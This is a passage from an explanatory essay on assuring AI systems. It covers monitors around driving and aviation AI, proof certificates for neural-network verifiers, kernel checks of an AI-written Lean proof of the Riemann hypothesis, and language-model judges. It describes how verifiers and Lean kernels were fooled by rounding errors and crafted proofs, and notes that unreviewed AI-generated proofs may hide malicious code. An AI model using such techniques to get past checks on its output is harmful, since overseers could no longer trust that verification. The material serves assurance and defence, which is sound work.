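One answer is to give the monitor cruder perception that doesn't use AI, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when any large object is ahead. Engineers can assure such a device, but it covers only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. A crude monitor also intervenes abruptly and too often. For example, a car's AI might correctly identify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, but the monitor would detect an unidentified obstacle and brake hard.

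Another answer is to give the monitor a separate AI perception system, with different sensors and training data. This probably helps on average, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that two such systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe that they do. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Two separate perception systems would probably both have lacked that situation in their training data.

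Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred design uses both answers in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in when conditions drift towards a boundary, and a strongly assured shutdown system acts if the others fail. The limitation system needs only modest assurance because it is there to make emergency shutdowns rare. In the car, a separate AI system would change lanes early to avoid the box, so the assured emergency brake would seldom be needed.

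This makes the crude monitor more acceptable, but it doesn't widen the range of dangers the monitor can detect. Protection against any other hazard still depends entirely on AI. The case for run-time assurance is therefore strongest where conventional instruments can measure the danger, as they can with altitude, position or the presence of a train on a track, and much weaker on a city street. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some monitors will need AI, and call for these to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. That is difficult to demonstrate for the same reason that the original AI was difficult to assure.

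### Aviation rules in December 2026

Aviation regulators have not yet settled how much credit a designer can claim for putting a monitor around an AI function. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They set general standards for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works cooperatively with them (Level 2). The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the programme. A second proposal is to apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

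EASA also publishes a concept paper, which gives technical guidance but is not law. In Issue 02, EASA suggests that if some risk remains after developers have assured the AI, they can monitor its output and switch to a traditional backup system when necessary. The safety assessment may then have to include requirements that keep this protection independent of the AI. This is essentially the Simplex design, although EASA presents it as an extra layer and not as a substitute for assuring the AI.

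EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation) systems. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still listed the paper as a proposal in early December. At Level 3, the responsible person may work remotely or may not be present. A monitor on such an aircraft could not simply alert a pilot and hand over control, so its automatic backup would have to handle the problem.

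The main technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983, is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. By the time of the presentation, the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

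The 2025 draft covers only systems that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It also cannot be used for anything above level C, a limit that SAE International and EUROCAE explain as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. Under this limit, a machine-learning function could not serve as the level A monitor in a Simplex design, but it could serve as the complex function if the designers justified level C for it. They would have to do so under ARP4754, because the draft leaves the existing standards for whole systems unchanged.

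An FAA-sponsored project from 2021 to 2024 examined run-time assurance as one of several ways to reduce the risks of AI in aircraft. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes and more research on real-time monitoring.

Some researchers are already looking beyond level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026), another FAA-sponsored report, sets out how a developer might argue that a machine-learning system for lining an aircraft up with a runway is safe enough for level A. The developer would present a structured safety argument, stating each premise openly so that others can challenge it.

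## Proof certificates for a neural network that avoids collisions

Engineers put monitors around neural networks because they cannot examine a large network well enough to trust it. If a network is small, a program called a *neural-network verifier* can sometimes prove, before the network enters service, that no input in a given range will produce a particular bad output. But verifiers are also complicated, and several have reported false claims as proven. Researchers have therefore built verifiers that also write a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can recheck.

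Here the verifier is the producer, and it produces a claim about the network. The checker is the program that rechecks the proof. Commitment happens when a developer relies on the claim and installs the network in an aircraft.

### ACAS Xu and one of its safety properties

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that advises a drone whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored it in tables. The tables took up about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained prototype neural networks to approximate them in under 3 megabytes.

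The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers of 50. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe that aircraft's position and heading, and both speeds. It gives five scores: one for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The advice with the best score goes to the drone.

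*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists safety properties that these networks should have. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Testing cannot establish this, because it always leaves untried values between the ones tested. Katz and colleagues instead proved the property for the 42 networks they tried it on.

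### How a verifier reaches a verdict

A verifier searches for a counterexample, here a head-on encounter for which "clear of conflict" gets the best score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

The search is possible because each neuron in these networks does a simple calculation. It adds up its inputs with fixed weights, then applies a function called a *ReLU*, which passes the total on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A neuron is "on" when it passes its total on and "off" when it outputs zero. Once the verifier assumes which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can tell whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution.

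Here is a network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons, *a* and *b*:

a = ReLU(2x)

b = ReLU(−x)

y = a + 3b

Suppose the property is that the output *y* always stays below 4. The verifier looks for an input that makes *y* at least 4. Since *a* can contribute at most 2 and 3*b* at most 3, for a total of 5, these limits do not rule out such an input. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases.

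| Neuron a | Neuron b | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x = 0 | y = −x | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | y = 2x | 2 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | y = −3x | 3 |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 4, so the property holds. The two neurons can never both be at their maximum.

Two neurons give four cases, but 300 give 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. Verifiers avoid most of these by working out tighter limits as they go. In the example, assuming *a* is on means that *x* is not negative, so *b* must output zero and the verifier doesn't need to split again. However, no known method keeps the number of cases manageable for every network, because the problem is NP-complete.

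A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes do neither.

### False claims from complete verifiers

In theory, a complete verifier that uses exact arithmetic never certifies a false claim. Most verifiers instead use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The network also runs on floating-point numbers, and its rounding errors may differ from the verifier's.

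Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this to fool networks that classify small pictures of handwritten digits or everyday objects. They used a complete verifier, MIPVerify, to certify that no change to a picture within a set limit per pixel would alter its classification. They darkened a certified picture until the verifier would only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the most damaging change within the limit, and nudged the result at random, by at most two ten-millionths of the brightness range at a time, until the real network misclassified it.

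Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 pictures from each of two collections, with five common ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded in half the cases with one fast method that has larger rounding errors. These figures are a poor guide to the verifier's false acceptance rate in ordinary use, because Jia and Rinard chose pictures at the edge of what it would certify, though an attacker could do the same.

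An attacker who supplies the network has an easier task. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier calculated. A company that relies on a verifier to vet a network it buys would be exposed to this attack.

Some false verdicts come from ordinary programming mistakes. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of test networks with hidden counterexamples known to its designers, so any verifier that reports that none exist is wrong. It exposed a bug in two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which both used a library that assumed two settings of a certain type of layer were always equal. When they were not, the library gave wrong results without warning. Comparing the two verifiers would not have revealed this common-mode failure. The tests also exposed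 errors in a third verifier, Marabou, whose developers suspected its connection to a commercial solver but could not identify the cause. The field's annual contest has since added a version of the benchmark (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

Comparing verifiers helps when they disagree. *DelBugV* (2023) explains that one of them must then have offered a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on it to see which verifier is wrong. This check isn't possible when both report that no counterexample exists, because they provide no input to run the network on.

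### A proof that a small program can recheck

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) gave Marabou a way to supply evidence for that second kind of verdict. Their method relies on Farkas' lemma, a result from linear algebra. If a set of linear inequalities cannot all hold, the lemma guarantees that multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction, and those numbers are the certificate.

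Take the third case in the table, where *a* is off and *b* is on. A counterexample would have to satisfy

x ≥ −1

y ≥ 4

y = −3x

Multiply the first line by 3 and add the second:

3x + y ≥ −3 + 4 = 1

By the third line, 3x + y = 0. The sum therefore reduces to 0 ≥ 1, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. Its certificate is the pair of multipliers 3 and 1. When *a* is on and *b* is off, the multipliers are 2 (for x ≤ 1) and 1, and the contradiction is 0 ≥ 2.

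The certificate for a whole network is a tree. Each branching point records a split on one neuron, and each end point, or leaf, holds the multipliers for one case. The checker works through the tree as follows:

1. It confirms that the tree starts from the right network and property.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the "on" and "off" cases of a single neuron, so that no case is missing.
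3. Where the verifier deduced a tighter limit, it confirms that the deduction follows one of a short list of permitted rules.
4. At each leaf, it multiplies, adds and confirms the contradiction.

Most of a verifier's complexity lies in the search, which the checker does not have to do. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the work of checking one set of multipliers grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

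The verifier can use imprecise arithmetic to find the multipliers. If rounding had turned the 3 above into 2.999, the sum would be −0.001*x* ≥ 1.001. Since *x* is at least −1, the left side is at most 0.001, so the inequality is still a contradiction. If the multipliers are too inaccurate to produce a contradiction, the checker rejects them.

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for 180 queries in total. Marabou reported that 113 of them had no counterexample, and its proofs for these had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries, and a proof is valid only if all its leaves are. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 cases to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed within 20 seconds each that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's verdicts on these queries were therefore correct,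 despite the checker's rejections. cvc5 would be far too slow to verify a whole network, but a single leaf is a much easier problem.

### Proving the checker correct

The first checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, replaced it with Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic. They wrote Imarabou in Imandra, a language in which programmers can run a program and prove theorems about it.

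Their central theorem is that if Imarabou accepts the multipliers at a leaf, the inequalities there have no solution. They also proved that the two branches of a split cover every possibility and that all eight permitted rules for tightening limits are valid. They left it to future work to combine these results into a proof that the whole program is sound. Mathematicians similarly rely on a small proof kernel to check the output of much larger software.

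On 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot, Imarabou took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attributed much of the difference to data structures they had chosen to make the program easier to reason about, so a faster version seems possible.

### What the proofs cost

In the 2022 tests, writing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much quicker than finding it. Memory was a bigger problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average ACAS Xu proof contained about 302,000 sets of multipliers, and that Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 queries.

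Marabou's proofs had included every limit it deduced, including many that no contradiction depended on. When Isac, Refaeli and colleagues traced each contradiction back and deleted whatever it did not use, the proofs shrank by about 80% and no query ran out of memory, though 29 ran out of time. The average time to check a proof fell from 66 seconds to about 9, while verification took about 13% longer. A further round of pruning reduced checking time by only about another second.

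PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the newest tool in this line of work, combines Marabou with a solver for true-or-false problems. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that other solvers also use, so an existing program called Carcara can check them. Carcara uses exact arithmetic, has far less code than PICID and comes from a different team. Nobody has formally proved Carcara correct, but other software can translate Alethe proofs for checkers with stronger guarantees.

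The researchers compared PICID with Marabou and with NeuralSAT, a faster verifier that writes less detailed proofs. These are the results for the 180 ACAS Xu queries:

| Verifier | Verdicts of "no counterexample" | Average time per verdict | Average time to check a proof | Proofs confirmed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, writing Alethe proofs | 82 | 522 s | 395 s | 82 |
| PICID | 95 | 631 s | 503 s | 94 |
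| PICID on 16 processor cores | 110 | 618 s | 1,014 s | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 76 s | 2,816 s | 58 |

(The averages cover different sets of queries, since the better verifiers also solved harder ones.)

NeuralSAT reached the most verdicts and was by far the fastest, but it had the fewest confirmed proofs. Its proofs leave out so many steps that its checker has to call another solver repeatedly, and that solver uses floating-point numbers, which brings back the original problem. A developer who needs a verdict quickly might still prefer NeuralSAT, but PICID would be more useful for convincing a regulator.

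PICID also made a mistake that shows why certificates are useful. On one query about a control system, it reported that no counterexample existed, although Marabou had found one. PICID's proof for that query contained "holes", steps it had marked as unproved, which corresponded to the cases it might have got wrong. Carcara found that two other proofs from the same set of queries were invalid. A user who accepted only complete, confirmed proofs would not have relied on any of these verdicts.

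These methods still work only for small networks. The largest in the PICID tests had 1,024 neurons, and even on 16 cores PICID solved only half of the queries in that set. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a Marabou proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and explores more compact proofs based on simplified versions of a network. Another team formally proved a whole verifier correct, which removes the need for certificates, but according to the PICID paper that verifier can handle only a few neurons.

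### What would still need review

Proof certificates would let a developer seek certification credit for a verifier's result by qualifying only the checker, an arrangement that FAQ D.7 of DO-330 discusses. Without them, the developer would have to qualify the verifier, which would be difficult given that *SoundnessBench* found bugs in several mature verifiers. Certificates would also let the developer upgrade the verifier at any time, because a new bug in its search could at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects.

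Even with the checker, people still need to review how software translates the network and the property into equations. Marabou and PICID both simplify the problem before they start recording a proof, so the certificate does not cover this step. If the simplification drops a constraint or changes a weight, the verifier will solve the wrong problem and the checker will confirm the solution. PICID settled some queries entirely during this step and produced no proof for them. In one set of queries about language-processing networks, 46 of the 246 verdicts of "no counterexample" had no proof for this reason.

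The network on the aircraft may also behave differently from the one in the equations. Computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get different answers. Project slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give an example in standard 64-bit arithmetic:

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

(1 + 1) + 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ + 2

The second answer is correct. In the first sum, the computer rounds away each 1 as it adds it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this difference between the ideal network and the deployed one. A checker that uses exact arithmetic cannot remove the difference, because the certificate is a proof about the ideal network.

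Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly stricter property than needed, by an arbitrary margin, does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because some networks magnify small errors enormously. They see more promise in networks restricted to coarse, evenly spaced values, which the verifier and the aircraft's computer can both calculate exactly. Developers can also verify the program that runs the network, rounding included, but current tools are not good at it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. Most attempts were inconclusive, and 213 of the 970 definite verdicts were wrong.

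Finally, somebody has to judge whether the property is the right one. In the precise version of the head-on property, the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. A proof of this property therefore doesn't cover the advice the drone received ten seconds earlier, when a turn could still have helped. The property also forbids only "clear of conflict", so a network could satisfy it and still advise a turn in the wrong direction.

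## How Lean checked an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and came without a paper that a person could read. The next day the Lean community certified it as correct.

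*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for people. Nobody could have refereed that in a day. The argument was accepted so quickly because several programs had checked every step and experts had already read the short formal statement that the steps lead to.

### How Lean checks a proof

A large part of Lean helps the author write a proof and turns it into a *proof term*, an expression that spells out every logical step. A small part, the *kernel*, checks the term and is the only part that anyone needs to trust. The proof term is therefore a certificate, like the records that Marabou writes when it verifies a neural network.

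Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap_parts (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that if *h* is a proof of "A and B", then "B and A" is true. The second line is the proof term. Lean treats each statement as a *type* and each proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by working out the type of the term:

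1. Since *h* proves "A and B", h.right proves B and h.left proves A.
2. And.intro combines two proofs into a proof of both statements, in the order given, so the whole term proves "B and A".
3. The first line asks for exactly that, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

If the author had put h.left before h.right, the second step would have produced "A and B", and the kernel would have rejected the proof. Some proofs also require calculation. To confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel simplifies both sides until they are the same.

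Authors seldom write terms by hand. They might instead type "by tauto" as the second line, which tells a search program to find a term. A mistake in that program does no harm as long as the kernel rejects any bad terms it produces.

### From release to certification

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other? Could it depend on a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.)

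Dozens of people compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed record, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports no errors in any of the 175,187 files. But compiling Lean code also runs parts of it, and hostile code could damage the computer or tamper with Lean's result. For this reason, *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category. The community therefore exported the proof terms to a 62-gigabyte data file with no executable code and gave that file to the kernels.

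Buzzard's third question is harder to answer than it looks, because the code could change what a symbol means somewhere in its 17 million lines. The theorem would then look like the Riemann hypothesis but state something else. To rule this out, the community wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis without proving it. A program called comparator then matched the challenge against Alpöge's theorem. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, comparator confirms that every definition used in the statement is identical in both files. A second, independently written tool made the same comparison and got the same result.

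Comparator also checks which axioms a proof uses. Without this check, a producer could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms:

- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Quot.sound*: equivalent objects can count as one, as ½ and 2/4 do.
- *Classical.choice*: it is possible to pick an element from any collection that has one.

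Several kernels then checked the proof.

| Kernel | Language | Relation to the others | Result on the 17-million-line proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | The original | Accepted every file |
| nanoda | Rust | Written separately by Chris Bailey | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Accepted every file, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
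| con-leche | Lean | Has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | A translation of con-leche | Accepted |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one type of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted it.

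Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. He reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the official kernel had accepted every file and that nanoda had found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on.

### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a 300,000-line edition that is easier for people to read. The theorems are identical to the originals, so nobody had to review the statements again. Rubinstein checked the short edition with comparator and six kernels. The sixth was a version of the official kernel that stops if the computer's memory becomes corrupted. All six accepted the proof after a five-hour run. Rubinstein ran comparator without its protective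 sandbox because Waterloo's computers did not allow it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

The rewrite lets many more people repeat the check. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the rewrite takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

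The Lean proof does not yet give mathematicians an explanation they can follow. Rubinstein has been writing one with the help of several AI models. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements, relying on the Lean code to prove them. Reading is also slower and less certain than Lean for checking a proof of this length. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof written by a person. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, but without a formal version no program could settle whether it was correct.

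### How independent the checks were

Acceptance by these six kernels is weaker evidence than six independent checks would be, because two are different builds of the official kernel, lean4lean imitates it, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. The six kernels represent roughly three separate lines of work.

Claude helped to find the proof, and it also wrote con-leche and con-leche's correctness proof under close human supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. By the standards of IEEE 1012, this is poor separation between producing the proof and checking it.

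Who runs the check matters less here than in a human review, because a kernel gives the same result whoever starts it. Sutherland and Rubinstein published their scripts or commands, and Sutherland posted the exported proof with a digital fingerprint, so anyone can repeat the work without Claude. Nanoda adds a further safeguard because Bailey wrote it separately and in a different language.

### Whether the statement is the right one

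A kernel cannot tell whether a formal statement says what mathematicians mean, which is the problem of specification fidelity. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if *n* is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive numbers.

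Somebody would have noticed this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had added the condition that *a* is less than zero. No natural number is less than zero, so the theorem would be true only because it applied to no numbers, and every kernel would accept a trivial proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because its formal statement is a single line that anyone with some mathematics can follow.

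| Part of Mathlib's definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀ (s : ℂ) | For every complex number *s* |
| riemannZeta s = 0 | at which the zeta function equals zero, |
| ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1) | apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| s ≠ 1 | and apart from 1, |
| s.re = 1 / 2 | the real part of *s* is ½. |

The third row has "n + 1" because *n* can be zero. The fourth row excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, and the condition stops that invented value from affecting the hypothesis.

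The line states the Riemann hypothesis correctly only if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is correct. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the theory in Mathlib and used it to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes. Such proofs are a useful test of the definition, since a badly wrong one would probably have made known theorems impossible to prove. Their paper came out in July 2025, sixteen months before Alpöge's proof, so the producer of the proof had no influence over the specification. According to the community's certificate, experts in both Lean and number theory had also vetted the statement.

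The community's certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the generalised one, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. Alpöge's release proves five theorems. pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that the statements of all but the original hypothesis came with the proof, so someone outside had to read those four afterwards. Rubinstein did, and explained why they match what number theorists mean.

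The statements of other theorems are much harder to check. Buzzard points to a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Another AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. The proof is evidence against errors like the one in the Fermat example, but not against a statement that is easier to prove than the intended theorem.

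Even a correct formal statement can have a description that overstates it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of a website applied Buzzard's questions to their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved.

### Bugs in the kernel

The first safeguard against kernel bugs is the kernel's small size, because people can study several thousand lines of code much more thoroughly than 17 million. But *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that soundness bugs tend to lie in cases the developer never thought of, and so never tested. It names two further safeguards, writing the kernel again independently and proving it correct.

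On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always end up at 1. The disproof was invalid, but the official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel lost track of certain unused parts of a definition and never checked them, so those parts could contain an invalid expression. Developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported, and they added the exploit to a public collection of tests.

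The two kernels had different bugs. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had a bug of its own, which its developers had already fixed in the current version. The disproof exploited both bugs by using the skipped part to hide an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

This danger differs from the one in the Knight–Leveson experiment, which fed programs random inputs. A random input will hardly ever trigger two rare, unrelated bugs at once, but someone who knows of both can build a single proof that uses them together. Statistical independence therefore offers little protection against an opponent who chooses the input. The practical defence is to keep every kernel up to date, so that the opponent has to find new bugs in all of them at once.

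Different kernels can also fail for the same reason. Lean's release notes describe another bug that let a user prove a falsehood, and nanoda accepted that proof too. The developers believed that lean4lean would have rejected it.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, doubts that rechecking is worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel missed, and he compared stored proof terms to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. Two days later, de Moura reported counterexamples. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI built for cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These were planned attacks, though, not errors in proofs that anyone had relied on.

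Paulson's other, more basic complaint is that Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition. The Collatz bug was in one of these rules. Isabelle and related systems derive such definitions outside the kernel from a few simple principles, so a mistake in the derivation cannot lead to a contradiction. Lean's developers are now simplifying their kernel but have not adopted that design.

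They have instead focused on proving kernels correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche's guarantee that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that a certain form of set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof of this guarantee, which is somewhat circular, but the circularity would do harm only if the proof itself exploited a bug in the official kernel.

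The guarantee also does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, or the basic routines it calls. Con-ron exists for that reason, and is written in Rust so that a fault in Lean's compiler would be unlikely to affect it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a real bug outside Lean's kernel, in the way Lean handled text, that made an absurd proof appear with Lean's marks of approval. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. A successful compilation was therefore not enough by itself, and the separate runs with nanoda and the other kernels mattered.

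Lean's logic could in principle be inconsistent even if every kernel implemented it perfectly. Earlier work showed that the logic is as safe as standard set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic. Mathematicians can express the Riemann hypothesis as such a statement, so anyone who accepts that extended set theory can accept the Lean proof.

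AI has made these attacks easier to find, but it may not tend to use them unless asked. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had released a much larger body of AI mathematics in October 2026, with 722 papers, about 45% of which had Lean code. It later withdrew three of the papers over a sign error. None of the three had been formalised, according to the Xena post.

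Three faulty papers are too few to show that Lean made the difference. If OpenAI had chosen at random which papers to formalise, there was about a one in six chance (0.55³ ≈ 0.17) that all three would fall in the unformalised group. If a single slip caused all three faults, the chance was about 55%. The better reason to trust the formalised papers is that Lean's kernel would not accept a proof in which a wrong sign broke a step.

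That protection covers only what the code states. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For many of the remaining papers, nobody had worked through Buzzard's four questions by mid-November, although he saw no reason to expect those papers to fail.

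## Language models that check other language models

Lean's kernel can check a proof because somebody has stated the theorem in a formal language. Most AI output has no formal specification to check against. Nobody can write one for a good research report, and few companies write one for ordinary software. Developers therefore often use a second language model, called a *judge*, to check the first one's work. Judges grade test answers, select training data and monitor AI agents.

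A language model judge is cheap to run and can read almost anything. The main doubt is whether it is independent of the model it checks, because both may have learned from much the same text and so make the same mistakes.

### How a judge works

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. Peng, Qi and colleagues tested 18 models in this role in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). When a model checked a research report, it received the original question, the report and one criterion, such as using only information from 2019 to 2023. The prompt told the model to answer "yes" or "no" with a short justification, and a program recorded the verdict. When a model checked a coding agent, it received the whole record of the agent's work, which averaged 49,400 tokens (words or parts of words).

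Human annotators labelled all 2,458 cases. Peng and colleagues scored the judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good outputs a judge accepts and the share of bad outputs it rejects. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding. The annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges did about as well as people.

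Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between passing bad outputs and blocking good ones, a difference that matters for a checker. A score of 90% could mean that a judge passes 1% of bad outputs and blocks 19% of good ones, or that it passes 19% of bad outputs and blocks 1% of good ones.

In an example condensed from a real case, a coding agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule. A judge model then had to decide whether the agent had kept its instructions hidden. It wrongly answered yes because the agent had not revealed the key.

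Small changes to the set-up can greatly affect a judge's performance. Telling judges to be strict raised one model's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Asking for verdicts on four or five coding criteria at once made every judge tested less accurate, often by more than 10 points.

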